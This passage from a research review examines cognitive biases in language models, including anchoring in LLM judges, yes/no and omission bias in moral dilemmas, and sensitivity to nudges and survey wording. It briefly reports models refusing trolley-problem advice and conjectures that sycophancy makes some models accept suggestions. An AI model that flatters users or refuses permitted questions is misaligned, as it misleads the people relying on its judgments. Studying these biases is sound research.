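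Compared with a prompt that mentioned no history, this lowered the average score by 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.41 for GPT-4.1, 0.27 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.25 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.23 for Qwen2.5-7B. The drop was at most 0.07 in the other three models, one of which, Llama-3.1-8B, had a drop indistinguishable from zero. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14 for GPT-4.1.

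If the number itself pulled the scores down, an earlier score of 1.0 should have lowered them more than one of 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 on individual texts, and the results differed between texts. On a piece of creative writing, the probability that the new score would begin with a 4 instead of a 5 rose from 7% to nearly 100%, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. An anchoring index compares one anchor with another, so it would not detect this change. On a summary, each additional point in the earlier score raised the new score by 0.27 points, an index of 0.27.

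A warning to disregard earlier scores and revision history reduced this 0.27 to about zero on the summary. But GPT-4.1 still gave lower scores when the prompt contained a history, by an average of 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it. The warning apparently stopped the size of the number from affecting the scores, but something else in the added text still lowered them. The experiment can't show what it was, because the attempt number and the earlier score always appeared together.

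The judges had no information showing that the earlier scores were random, so lowering a grade after seeing a poor one could be reasonable deference to another grader. That would explain the result on the summary, but it does not explain the result on the creative text well, because a score of 1.0 is much stronger evidence of a bad text than a score of 3.9.

Deference also turned some correct decisions into wrong ones. Kapetanovic and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label from a supposed earlier check on 219 marketing messages, and its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the wrong label was present. Drawing the model's attention to the anchor might help in other settings. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), asking models to restate the anchor before answering lowered anchoring on all five questions, while longer reasoning did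 not. Five questions were too few for a statistically significant result.

### Dividing the effect among parts of a prompt

*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) examined the probabilities of all the answers from 0% to 100% to detect changes too small to alter a model's answer. The study tested six small, older open models, including GPT-2, Phi-2 and Llama-2-7B, with prompts modeled on the United Nations experiment. For each anchor, Valencia-Clavijo rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1 and used them to calculate the average answer. Raising the anchor from 10 to 65 raised the typical model's estimate by 7.17 percentage points, an index of about 0.13. Some prompts produced much larger shifts, and a few moved the estimate in the opposite direction.

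Valencia-Clavijo then used Banzhaf values, which come from the study of voting power, to estimate how much the anchor contributed. The method divides the prompt into four parts: the opening scene, the comparison question, the request for an estimate and the anchor number. It measures how much adding the anchor changes an answer's log-probability under every combination of the other three parts, and averages the eight results:

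β = (1/8) × Σ [v(S with the anchor) − v(S without it)]

Here S is a combination of the prompt's other parts and v is the log-probability of a given answer. Suppose a prompt has only two parts, an anchor and a question, and the log-probability of "45%" is −5.0 with neither, −4.5 with the anchor alone, −4.0 with the question alone and −3.0 with both. Adding the anchor raises the log-probability by 0.5 without the question and by 1.0 with it. The anchor's Banzhaf value is the average, 0.75, which corresponds to making the answer about 2.1 times as probable.

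In GPT-Neo-125M, a higher anchor usually raised the estimate but lowered the anchor's average contribution, as measured by its Banzhaf value. This mismatch is weak evidence about how anchoring works, because the average weights all 101 answers equally. A number that made high answers more probable and low answers less probable could shift the estimate a long way and still have an average contribution of zero. Some of the combinations of prompt parts are also unnatural prompts, such as a comparison question that ends before giving the number. Valencia-Clavijo notes that the method measures the influence of parts of the prompt and does not identify mechanisms inside the model.

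### Tracing the number through the network

Activation patching tests the model's internal states directly. Huang and colleagues applied it to Llama-3.1-8B in three steps:

1. They ran the model on a normal prompt and saved its hidden states.
2. They ran it again with random noise added to the tokens of interest, such as the anchor, the words "higher" and "lower" and the subject of the question. This disrupted the prediction.
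3. They repeated the noisy run but restored one saved state, at a single token and layer.

If restoring a state brings the prediction much closer to the original, that state carries information the model uses. Huang and colleagues tested this on 10 questions where the model had already shown anchoring. Restoring the anchor-related states helped only in the first half of the network's 32 layers, and usually less than restoring the states for the question's subject. They concluded that anchoring is shallow, meaning it acts mainly in the early layers.

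That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The network copies information between tokens as a prompt passes through its layers, so by the middle layers, information about the anchor may have moved to the final token, where the model computes its answer. Restoring the anchor's state would then no longer help, even if the anchor affected the answer in a later layer.

Owusu and colleagues examined both components and the connections between them. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine numerical options. They put the anchor in a sentence about a slot machine, and in a control prompt they replaced the number with a string of Xs of the same token length. For a question whose answer was 27 days, the anchors were 15 and 49. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with and without instruction training.

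The main measure was the correct answer's lead, meaning its score minus the score of the option that matched the anchor. The anchor reduced this lead in every model, with average reductions ranging from 0.12 to 7.10 across models. A reduction of 0.12 barely changes the odds between the two options, while a reduction of 7.10 cuts the odds in favor of the correct answer by a factor of about 1,200. Averaged over all nine options, the models' estimates moved toward the anchor by 2 to 20% of the range.

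Part of this effect could come from the model repeating the anchor. The anchor was always among the options, so a tendency to favor a number that had just appeared would reduce the lead and shift the average even if the model made no new estimate. The number of options also mattered. With nine options, instruction-trained Qwen shifted in the expected direction after both anchors on 66% of questions, compared with 2% with two options.

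Patching every connection separately would take a great many runs, so Owusu and colleagues used attribution patching, which estimates the effects from gradients:

estimated effect ≈ change in the signal × gradient of the lead

If the anchor changes a signal from 2 to 5, and each unit of that signal lowers the lead by 0.1, the estimated effect on the lead is −0.3. The most accurate version of this estimate averaged the gradient over several steps between the control prompt and the anchored prompt.

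They then tested whether the highest-ranked connections accounted for the effect. They kept those connections at their values from the control prompt and set everything else to its value from the anchored prompt. If the lead is 3 without the anchor and 1 with it, and the chosen connections bring it back to 2.8, they recover 90% of the difference. Across a range of set sizes, the connections recovered 92 to 97% on average, compared with 60 to 71% for sets of whole components ranked by the same method. Much of the anchoring in these models therefore depends on how components pass information to one another, and describing it as the product of a few biased components would be inaccurate.

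About two-thirds of the top 5% of connections for low anchors were also in the top 5% for high anchors, and connections found with one kind of anchor worked almost as well for the other. Instruction training changed which connections mattered more than the kind of anchor did. For low anchors, the top 5% found in the Qwen model without instruction training recovered 92% of the effect in that model, but the top 5% found in the instruction-trained version recovered only 29% of it. In Llama, the important connections started mostly in the earlier layers, which fits the result from Huang and colleagues, but in Qwen they started in the middle and later layers.

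These experiments show that the anchor changes the answer through connections that researchers can find and alter. They don't show that the anchor bypasses anything like reasoning, because good evidence, such as a doctor's record of 49 days, would also have to reach the answer through connections in the network. In the experiment by Owusu and colleagues, every anchor came from the slot machine. A more telling experiment would trace the same number through the network when the prompt attributes it to a slot machine and when the prompt attributes it to a reliable source, and check whether the description of the source controls how much the number influences the answer.

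## Do a model's moral judgments and stated preferences survive rewording?

Moral dilemmas have no answer key, so testers usually read a model's answer as an expression of its values. If rewording the same choice reverses the answer, neither answer is good evidence of those values. Such reversals are common in models from 2024 to 2026, especially when the model doesn't strongly favor either option and has to answer yes or no. Recent models' judgments are much steadier when testers average over several wordings or let the models answer in their own words.

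### Choosing inaction and answering "no"

Omission bias is a tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by not acting. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people with four models released by 2024 (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1). In the first study, the models and 285 Americans responded to 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to expose unethical practices, and nine conflicts between self-interest and the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*). In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did.

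The default also affected how altruistic the models seemed. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it required none. Someone who hates their job but helps many people by doing it would therefore get different advice from someone considering such a job.

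The preprint *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024) reports two further studies with 474 and 491 people. Both found the omission bias again, and both found that most of the models, but not people, tended to answer "no". The third study used everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum and asked about both a behavior and its opposite. 404 Media gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model that answers "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and when asked whether to stay on it has given opposite recommendations. The average difference between the two forms of question was 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 in the four models.

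To find the source of these biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained to be a chatbot showed both biases. The version with only the initial training did not, and neither did Centaur, which was further trained on data from psychology experiments. This suggests that the biases come from chatbot training specifically rather than from further training in general, though the evidence is from only one model family.

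### Separating the word from the judgment

An answer of "no" to "Do you approve?" combines a judgment, a word and a place in the list of options. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated them in 1.35 million runs with ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, using 20 dilemmas. In each dilemma, one course of action does harm or breaks a moral rule for a greater benefit. Some prompts asked whether the model approved of that course and others whether it opposed it. If p₊ is the share of runs that support the course when "yes" means support, and p₋ is the share when "no" means support, then

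stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1 and pull = p₊ − p₋

Stance and pull both range from −1 to 1. If a model supports the course of action in 40% of runs when "yes" means support and in 80% when "no" means support, its stance is 0.2, slightly in favor, and its pull is −0.4, toward "no".

Huang then reversed the order in which the prompt printed "yes" and "no". Half the sum of the two pulls measures the effect of the word, and half their difference measures the effect of position. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off, the pull was −0.91 when "yes" came first, with −0.70 from the word and −0.21 from a preference for the last option. These figures imply a pull of −0.49 when "no" came first.

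A pull toward "no" could still reflect a tendency to reject whatever the question proposes. Huang tested this by replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varying which label stood for which verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then had no detectable preference for either verdict (0.04), so its bias depended on the word and its position. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Luna had a pull of only −0.08 in the yes/no test, which chance could explain, but a pull of 0.42 toward the affirmative verdict with neutral labels. This preference appeared in all 15 combinations of labels and reasoning levels, ranging from 0.16 to 0.42.

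The two results for Luna seem to conflict. "Yes" is always the affirmative verdict in a yes/no question, so a strong pull toward affirming should also produce a pull toward "yes". An opposite pull toward the word "no" may have canceled it, or the model may favor affirmation only when the options have neutral labels. In either case, Luna would appear almost unbiased on a yes/no test with balanced wording and order.

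Close calls account for much of the instability, as they do with option order. Huang modeled the probability of supporting the course as

p± = σ((θ ± m) / s)

where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, θ is the model's stance as measured by separate ratings, m is the shift caused by the wording and s is how gradually the answer changes as the stance changes. Suppose that m and s are both 0.2. When θ is 0, the two wordings give 73% and 27% support, a difference of 46 points. When θ is 0.8, they give 99% and 95%. A test containing only clear cases would therefore miss the bias. Gemini 3 Flash had a small overall pull, but only three dilemmas were close calls for it, and the fitted model attributed the small figure to two larger biases in opposite directions.

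The ratings behind θ were fairly stable. Models rated each course and its alternative under 24 combinations of scale, direction and wording, and the typical spread between equivalent versions was 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1. Huang also let models state a decision in their own words and had two other models classify it. Both classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 responses and never assigned opposite decisions to the same response. Across the dilemmas, these decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 with the ratings. The agreement suggests the models had a consistent view of most dilemmas, which the answer to a single yes/no question could misrepresent. However, the dilemmas were familiar, and models may have learned standard responses to them in training.

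Huang's results narrow the finding by Cheung and colleagues. Some newer models still lean strongly toward "no", but Claude Sonnet 5 leaned toward "yes", so the lean toward "no" is not a general trait of language models. Huang did not rerun the comparison with people or test omission bias.

### Omission bias when the default changes

To test for omission bias, researchers have to change what happens if nobody acts. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this with 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which is now suffering, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In one version, the friend waits for instructions, and the question is whether the driver will have the friend kill the deer. In the other, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether the driver will stop the friend.

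A model should answer "yes" and then "no" if it favors killing the deer, or "no" and then "yes" if it opposes it. Lee and colleagues counted "no" to both as omission bias and "yes" to both as action bias. The table gives the share of scenarios in each group for seven of the 13 models they tested.

| Model | Inaction in both | Action in both | Same outcome in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
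| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

The choice of scenarios raised these rates. Lee and colleagues had a model answer each scenario from five philosophical perspectives, such as utilitarianism and care ethics, and kept only the scenarios where at least two perspectives consistently favored opposite outcomes. Across the eight models in the main experiment, the average rate of inaction in both versions was 30% in the selected scenarios, compared with about 17% in a random sample from the full set.

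Inaction also always meant answering "no", so the test cannot separate omission bias from a tendency to answer "no". A model that answered "no" to everything would score 100% for omission bias. This matters for Claude Sonnet 4.5 because Huang measured a strong tendency to answer "no" in that model. Asking whether the driver will let the friend go ahead would help, because "yes" would then mean inaction.

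Even so, Lee and colleagues' results make a general preference for inaction less plausible. GPT-4o was among the models in which Cheung and colleagues found omission bias, but in Lee and colleagues' study it chose action in both versions slightly more often than inaction. The scenarios and prompts differed, so both findings can be right. Lee and colleagues did not test people, so their results cannot show whether the bias is still stronger in models than in people.

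Some attempts to correct the bias made it worse. When the prompt asked for a tentative answer, then told the model to imagine the opposite default before answering again, the average rate rose from 30.0% to 56.7%. Lee and colleagues suggest that models may use later reasoning to justify an early preference for inaction. Asking for a general moral principle before the answer lowered the average to 20.7%, but raised the rate for Llama-3.1-8B from 49.1% to 89.6%.

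### Relabeling driverless-car dilemmas

The Moral Machine experiment asked the public whom a driverless car should spare when its brakes fail. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, gave similar dilemmas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. The models' choices broadly matched people's preferences for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, although those of PaLM 2 and Llama 2 differed from people's preferences in other ways.

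Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, reproduced the result for Llama 2 and then changed the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". With the new labels, the model almost always chose B or gave no valid answer, and nearly all its apparent preferences reversed.

Oh and Demberg checked how the dilemmas had been constructed and found that the labels were not balanced. Case 1 spared the larger group in about 75% of the dilemmas where the groups differed in size, and it spared the pets in about 75% of the dilemmas between humans and pets. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have seemed to favor larger groups and pets, even though its answers didn't depend on who was spared.

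Oh and Demberg corrected this imbalance and put 50,000 dilemmas to four open models from 2023 and 2024, each in 16 formats. The largest, Llama 3.1 70B, made the same choice in all 16 formats for only 12.6% of the dilemmas, and the other three did so for at most 1.3%. Some choices would probably have changed even without rewording, because the models' answers were partly random.

Oh and Demberg ran a more detailed test, using dilemmas in which the groups differed in only one respect. They compared a model's choices on the original prompt, a reworded version, and the same rewording with letter labels, and counted a change unless all three choices matched. Random guessing would produce a change 75% of the time. For Llama 3.1 70B, the average was 70% when the choice was between men and women, 22% between more and fewer lives, and 16% between humans and pets. For humans and pets, the rate was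 4 to 7% for five of the seven rewordings, but 54% when the prompt listed Case 2 before Case 1.

The results for Llama 3.1 70B support a narrower claim than Oh and Demberg's conclusion that the models lack the capability for moral reasoning in dilemmas. The model preferred humans over pets under most rewordings, but its choices between men and women were close to random. Those choices do not necessarily show bad reasoning, because a model with no preference will look inconsistent when it is forced to choose.

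### "Should" and "should not"

Elkins and Chun tested negation in 23 models and 14 scenarios, with 30 runs for each wording. The models had to agree or disagree with a proposed decision, such as robbing a store to pay for medical care. Besides the "should" and "should not" statements, two wordings linked the action to its goal, in the form "save X even if Y" or "not save X if Y". The table shows how often, on average, answers were scored as support for the action.

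| Wording | Small open models | US commercial models | Chinese commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should do it | 29% | 25% | 31% |
| Should not do it | 80% | 40% | 27% |
| Goal, even if it requires the action | 46% | 34% | 34% |
| Not the goal, if it requires the action | 97% | 61% | 49% |

Elkins and Chun suggest that models react to the action and ignore the word "not". The small models' answers to the first two wordings fit this explanation, since they disagreed with "should" 71% of the time and with "should not" 80% of the time. But a general tendency to disagree would produce the same pattern. Testing actions that a model strongly favors would help distinguish the two explanations, because a model that ignored "not" would agree with both statements, while a model with a strong tendency to disagree would reject both.

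The highest figure, 97%, is also the hardest to interpret, because the wordings that mention a goal are not strictly equivalent to the others. Someone can reject giving up a goal without supporting the action, perhaps because they hope to reach the goal another way.

For each model and scenario, Elkins and Chun measured the gap between the highest and lowest rates of support across the four wordings. The average gap was 52 points. Chance adds to the gap, since a model that supported an action half the time under every wording would still show a gap of about 19 points in 30 runs. Averages for individual models ranged from 0 for Gemini 3 Flash to 100 for OLMo-3-7B, with 20 for GPT-5.1 and 71 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A model that disagreed with every statement would also score 100.

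### Are reasoning models more utilitarian?

In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push someone in front of the trolley. A simple utilitarian view, which aims to minimize deaths, favors acting in both cases. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) reported that the reasoning model o1-mini gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, and attributed the difference to reasoning.

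*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) repeated the experiment with four models from 2024 and 2025. The original prompt told the model that it knew the trolley problem and asked, "Should I pull the lever?" Another version described the scenario in full, and a third asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. The table gives the share of utilitarian answers in 100 runs. The last two models are reasoning models.

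| Model | Trolley: original | Trolley: described | Trolley: permissible | Footbridge: original | Footbridge: described | Footbridge: permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 100% | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 7% | 0% | 92% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2% | 71% | 53% |
| o3 | 86% | 94% | 97% | 5% | 43% | 9% |

On the trolley problem, GPT-4o differed from the reasoning models only with the original prompt. It refused or gave no clear answer in 69% of those runs, which explains its low score better than opposition to the action does. Himmelreich attributes the refusals to the request for advice. But when the prompt described the scenario in full and was otherwise unchanged, GPT-4o answered "yes" every time, so the request cannot be the whole explanation. It seems to have caused refusals only when the prompt named the problem without describing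 it.

Himmelreich also cites GPT-4o-mini as a model that gives utilitarian answers without reasoning. But it answered "yes" to the trolley problem even when a further prompt reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no", so its 100% rate of utilitarian answers is weak evidence of its moral views.

The footbridge results give the original claim more support. With a full description, the two reasoning models chose to push the person in 71% and 43% of runs, while the other two models never did. The comparison is less clear when the models are asked whether pushing is permissible, because GPT-4o-mini then gave the most utilitarian answers. That version also changes the question, since someone can consistently think an action is permissible without thinking that anyone should do it.

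The share of runs in which GPT-4o answered "yes" to the original trolley prompt also changed over time, from 30% on March 5, 2026, to 14% nine days later, although the model version and settings were the same. Himmelreich suggests that OpenAI may have changed its safety filters or another part of the service.

### Preferences between outcomes

Researchers also study a model's values by asking it to choose between many pairs of outcomes. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) used this method to test a claim by Mazeika and others (2025) that language models have coherent preferences, and that coherence increases with scale. It changed the outcomes themselves, whereas Yazan's comparison of personal qualities changed only their order.

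If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. Ajayi and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write three weaker and three stronger versions of statements from the earlier study. For example, versions of a statement about a pain-relieving drug could range from slight to complete relief. After people reviewed the sets and GPT-5.5 checked the order of the versions, 100 sets of seven remained.

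The models compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each, with the option order reversed in half of the runs. A set passed against a given statement if the model never chose a stronger version less often than a weaker one. With reasoning off, the pass rate was 25.3% for GPT-5.4 Nano, 54.1% for GPT-5.4 Mini and 41.3% for the full GPT-5.4. With reasoning on, the rates were 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%. The full model was less coherent than Mini in both settings, which is evidence against a simple link between scale and coherence.

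The criterion is strict, because one small drop anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure. If each of the six steps between versions independently held 95% of the time, only 74% of the sets would pass. At 80% per step, 26% would pass. But a model that always chose the same statement, however weak or strong the version, would pass. Ajayi and colleagues also measured the overall trend to help interpret the failures.

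Unlike failures caused by option order or the word "no", these failures occur even when the format stays the same. They suggest that a model's choices do not always follow the strength of the reasons, though whether agency requires that much coherence is a separate question. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) discusses coherence under changes of form but tests changes in deployment context. A change in context can be a reason to choose differently, as when a person gives different advice as a doctor and as a friend, so a preference that varies with context is not necessarily incoherent.

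## Are models more easily swayed than people?

Some models are more easily swayed than people, but this depends on the cue as well as the model. In one choice task, most older or smaller models followed defaults, suggestions or highlighting more often than people did, while GPT-5 and two other strong models from 2025 did not differ measurably from people. Older models also changed their survey answers when the questions contained scrambled words, which people can usually read. Even when models respond as people do, the cause may be different, because their training texts contain both people's biased judgments and descriptions of famous experiments on bias.

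### A game with hidden prizes

Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, adapted a game that Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths (2023) had designed to study nudges in people. The game is a table with a row for each kind of prize and a column for each basket. Players can see how many points each prize is worth, but not how many of them a basket holds. They can pay to reveal cells one at a time before choosing a basket, which gives them

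earnings = Σ (points per prize × number of that prize in the chosen basket) − cost of the revealed cells

The prize values add up to 30 points, and the numbers in the cells range from 0 to 10. Choosing at random earns 150 points on average, and the best strategy earns about 184.

To play well, a player has to work out which cells are worth revealing. Suppose two baskets look equally good, and a cell in one of them is equally likely to hold three or seven prizes worth 17 points each. If it holds seven, that basket is 34 points better than expected. If it holds three, the player can take the other basket and lose nothing. Revealing the cell therefore gains 17 points on average, and only 2 points are deducted for doing so. If each prize were worth only 1 point, the average gain would be 1 point, which is less than the deduction.

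*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) tested eight models, and the later version of the paper covers 14, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5. The models played a text version of the game, calling functions to reveal cells and choose baskets. Each model played roughly 300 to 340 games per kind of nudge and prompting method, and the researchers compared its choices with the ones people had made in matching games.

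### Defaults, suggestions and highlighting

In half of the default games, players could accept a preselected basket at the start. It was always the basket with the most prizes, regardless of their value. People chose that basket 51% of the time when it was not the default and 88% when it was.

In the highlighting games, players spent 1 point to reveal a cell in one randomly chosen row and 3 points to reveal a cell in any other row. People started in the 1-point row 94% of the time when it held the most valuable prize and 57% of the time when it did not. The table compares people with four of the more sensitive models.

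| | Chose the basket offered as the default | Started in the cheaper row when another prize was worth more |
|---|---|---|
| People | 88% | 57% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 94% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 83% |
| o3 Mini | 100% | 93% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 95% |

In the 2025 analysis, four models that always accepted the default earned about 180 points, compared with 175 for people, so accepting it more often than people did was not a mistake in this game. People were not very selective either, since they accepted the default about as often when another basket was better as when it was not. But high earnings cannot show that a model judged this default to be worth taking, because a model that accepts any default would earn just as much here.

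A lower price is a real incentive, so highlighting is not strictly a nudge. Still, the discount was only 2 points, and information about a low-value prize is often worth less than that. People adjusted for this more than most of the models did. Claude 3 Haiku made the opposite error, starting in the cheaper row only 1% of the time even when that row held the most valuable prize.

In the suggestion games, a message recommended a basket either at the start or after the player had made a provisional choice. People took 35% of early suggestions and 25% of late ones. At least eight models took early suggestions significantly more often than people. In the 2025 analysis, the rates ranged from 62% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 99% for Claude 3 Haiku. Many models took 42 to 77% of late suggestions, but Gemini 2.5 Flash took 13% and o3 Mini took 7%.

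The suggested basket was random, but the message was still informative because it revealed the largest number in that basket for free. In one example, the suggested basket has eight prizes worth 19 points each, and the only other prize in the game is worth 11 points. Even with just four of the other prize, that basket would be worth 196 points (8 × 19 + 4 × 11), well above the average of 150. Accepting this suggestion would be sensible, so the acceptance rate alone doesn't measure error, and earnings are better evidence. In the 2025 analysis, GPT-4o earned 171 points without a suggestion, the same as people. With an early suggestion, it earned no more than 159, while people's earnings hardly changed.

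The size of the gap also depends on the analysis. The 2025 version put people's acceptance of late suggestions at 34% instead of 25%, using the same human data but a different statistical model. The gap remains large for a language model that accepts nearly every suggestion, but it shrinks from 17 percentage points to 8 for one that accepts 42%.

GPT-5, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not differ significantly from people on any of these three nudges, although the test could have missed moderate differences. Adding examples of games played by people sometimes made the other models reveal cells in a more human-like way, but they remained more sensitive to the nudges than people. Cherep and colleagues suggested in 2025, but did not test, that one cause might be sycophancy (a tendency, learned from human feedback, to go along with the user).

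### Nudges based on limited mental resources

A nudge can also help people by drawing their attention to the most useful information. *Optimal nudging* describes how to design such nudges with a resource-rational model, which assumes that people weigh the benefits and drawbacks of further thought near-optimally. In the prize game, such a person keeps revealing cells only while the expected gain outweighs the points and effort required. The designer uses this model to find which cells to reveal in advance to maximize expected earnings.

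Every game in this part of the experiment began with six cells revealed for free. Three were chosen at random. The other three were also chosen at random in some games, were those with the most extreme numbers in others, and were chosen by the resource-rational model in the rest. People's average earnings in these three conditions were 163, 170 and 175 points, respectively. GPT-5 earned 172, 177 and 180, and Claude 3 Haiku earned 149, 152 and 161. GPT-4o Mini stayed between 130 and 138 points, less than it would have earned by choosing at random, because it paid to reveal far too many cells.

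Since the number of free cells never changed, the gains came from better information, and the models that improved were responding at least partly to its value. Claude 3 Haiku was one of them, even though it also took almost every early suggestion, so a model can follow cues too readily and still make some use of good information.

### Survey wording and spelling mistakes

Survey researchers have long known that small changes in a question can shift people's answers. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested whether models reproduce five of these effects:

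- Acquiescence: people tend to agree when a question begins with words such as "Wouldn't you agree".
- Allow and forbid: people are more willing to say that something should not be allowed than that it should be forbidden.
- Response order: people favor options near the top of a written list.
- Opinion floating: adding a "don't know" option draws some people away from the middle of a scale.
- Odd and even scales: removing the middle option moves people to the mild options on either side.

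The study used 2,578 pairs of questions based on surveys by the Pew Research Center. The nine models, all released by 2023, were two versions of GPT-3.5, six versions of Llama 2, and Solar, which is a further-trained Llama 2. Each model answered every question 50 times, and none reproduced all five effects.

Llama 2 70B came closest to the human pattern, shifting 2 to 12 percentage points in the same direction as people on four of the effects. On allow and forbid, it shifted 42 points the other way, but something other than the two verbs may explain that reversal. Answer A usually meant "yes" in both versions, so a model that always chose A would answer "yes" to both allowing and forbidding the same thing, which would give a score of −100. Some pairs also differed in more than the verb. One asked about advertisers using facial recognition in the first version and employers using it in the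 second.

The researchers also introduced three kinds of spelling mistakes, such as scrambling the middle letters of words to turn "private citizens" into "pvarite citziens". Leading wording raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's agreement by 5.5 points, but scrambling the same questions lowered it by 28.7 points. Llama 2 70B was much steadier. The paper's main text mentions effects of spelling on three of the five question types for this model, but the detailed results show a significant effect on only one.

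Chat versions of Llama 2, which had further training on human feedback, reacted less to most changes in wording than versions without that training, but spelling mistakes affected them 81% more on average.

Tjuatja and colleagues did not give the altered questions to people. They expected people to ignore the mistakes because research on reading shows that people can recognize scrambled words, but that research does not show that people's survey answers stay the same. A shift of 28.7 points would be surprising in people, but smaller shifts are harder to interpret without a human comparison.

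### Preferences and beliefs

Newer models are not uniformly less biased than older ones. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put 16 classic questions to 12 models released between 2022 and 2024. Six were about preferences, such as choices between gambles, and ten were about beliefs, such as probability estimates. The researchers labeled an answer rational if it fit standard economic theory, human-like if it matched the usual human error, and "other" if it did neither.

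In one preference question, a person gets $1,000 and chooses between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In a second version, the person gets $2,000 and chooses between a certain loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both versions offer $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, but most people take the certain option in the first and gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in all 100 runs. Llama 3 70B took the certain option in both versions.

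The table shows how many questions of each kind received mostly human-like or mostly rational answers.

| Model | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers | Belief questions with mostly rational answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 of 6 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 of 6 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-4 | 3 of 6 | 8 of 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 of 6 | 5 of 10 |

These four models gave human-like answers to preference questions 27 points more often than their predecessors, and rational answers to belief questions 41 points more often. They also gave rational answers to belief questions 24 points more often than smaller models of the same generation. They gave human-like answers to preference questions 22 points more often than those smaller models, but chance could explain that difference. The comparison by size is less certain for OpenAI's models because the study treated GPT-4o as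 a smaller GPT-4, although GPT-4o's size is not public.

Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more human-like, while more training data and computing power make their beliefs more accurate, but they tested neither idea. They asked only six preference questions, so the pattern may also depend on which ones they chose.

### Three patterns of likeness and difference

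A model can resemble people in the direction of an effect but not in its size. It can also respond to a cue that has little or no effect on people. The results so far fall into three patterns:

- Same direction and similar size: in the two-step anchoring test, several of the models that Huang and colleagues tested were within or near the usual human range. The responses of GPT-5, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to defaults and suggestions also belong here.
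- Same direction but larger: examples include the response of many older or smaller models to defaults and early suggestions, and the omission bias that Cheung and colleagues found in four models from 2024. Some models also had a larger framing gap than people did in the original disease problem, although they answered different problems.
- Sensitivity to cues people ignore: GPT-3.5 Turbo's reaction to scrambled words is the clearest case. Sensitivity to colons and extra spaces probably belongs here too, but the main experiments on format did not test people.

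*The Long Road to the Same Answer* points out that studies do not always distinguish a model whose answers stay the same when people's would shift from one whose answers shift in the opposite direction. Llama 3 70B did not reverse its choice in the question about $1,000 and $2,000, whereas the base versions of Llama 2 shifted in the opposite direction from people on questions worded with "allow" or "forbid".

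The size of an effect is also harder to compare between models and people than its direction. A figure of 72% for people usually means that 72 out of 100 different people chose an option. Running one model 100 times is closer to asking one person the same question 100 times, and a person with a settled view would give the same answer nearly every time. GPT-4's rate of 100% therefore doesn't show that it is more biased than a typical person in the human majority.

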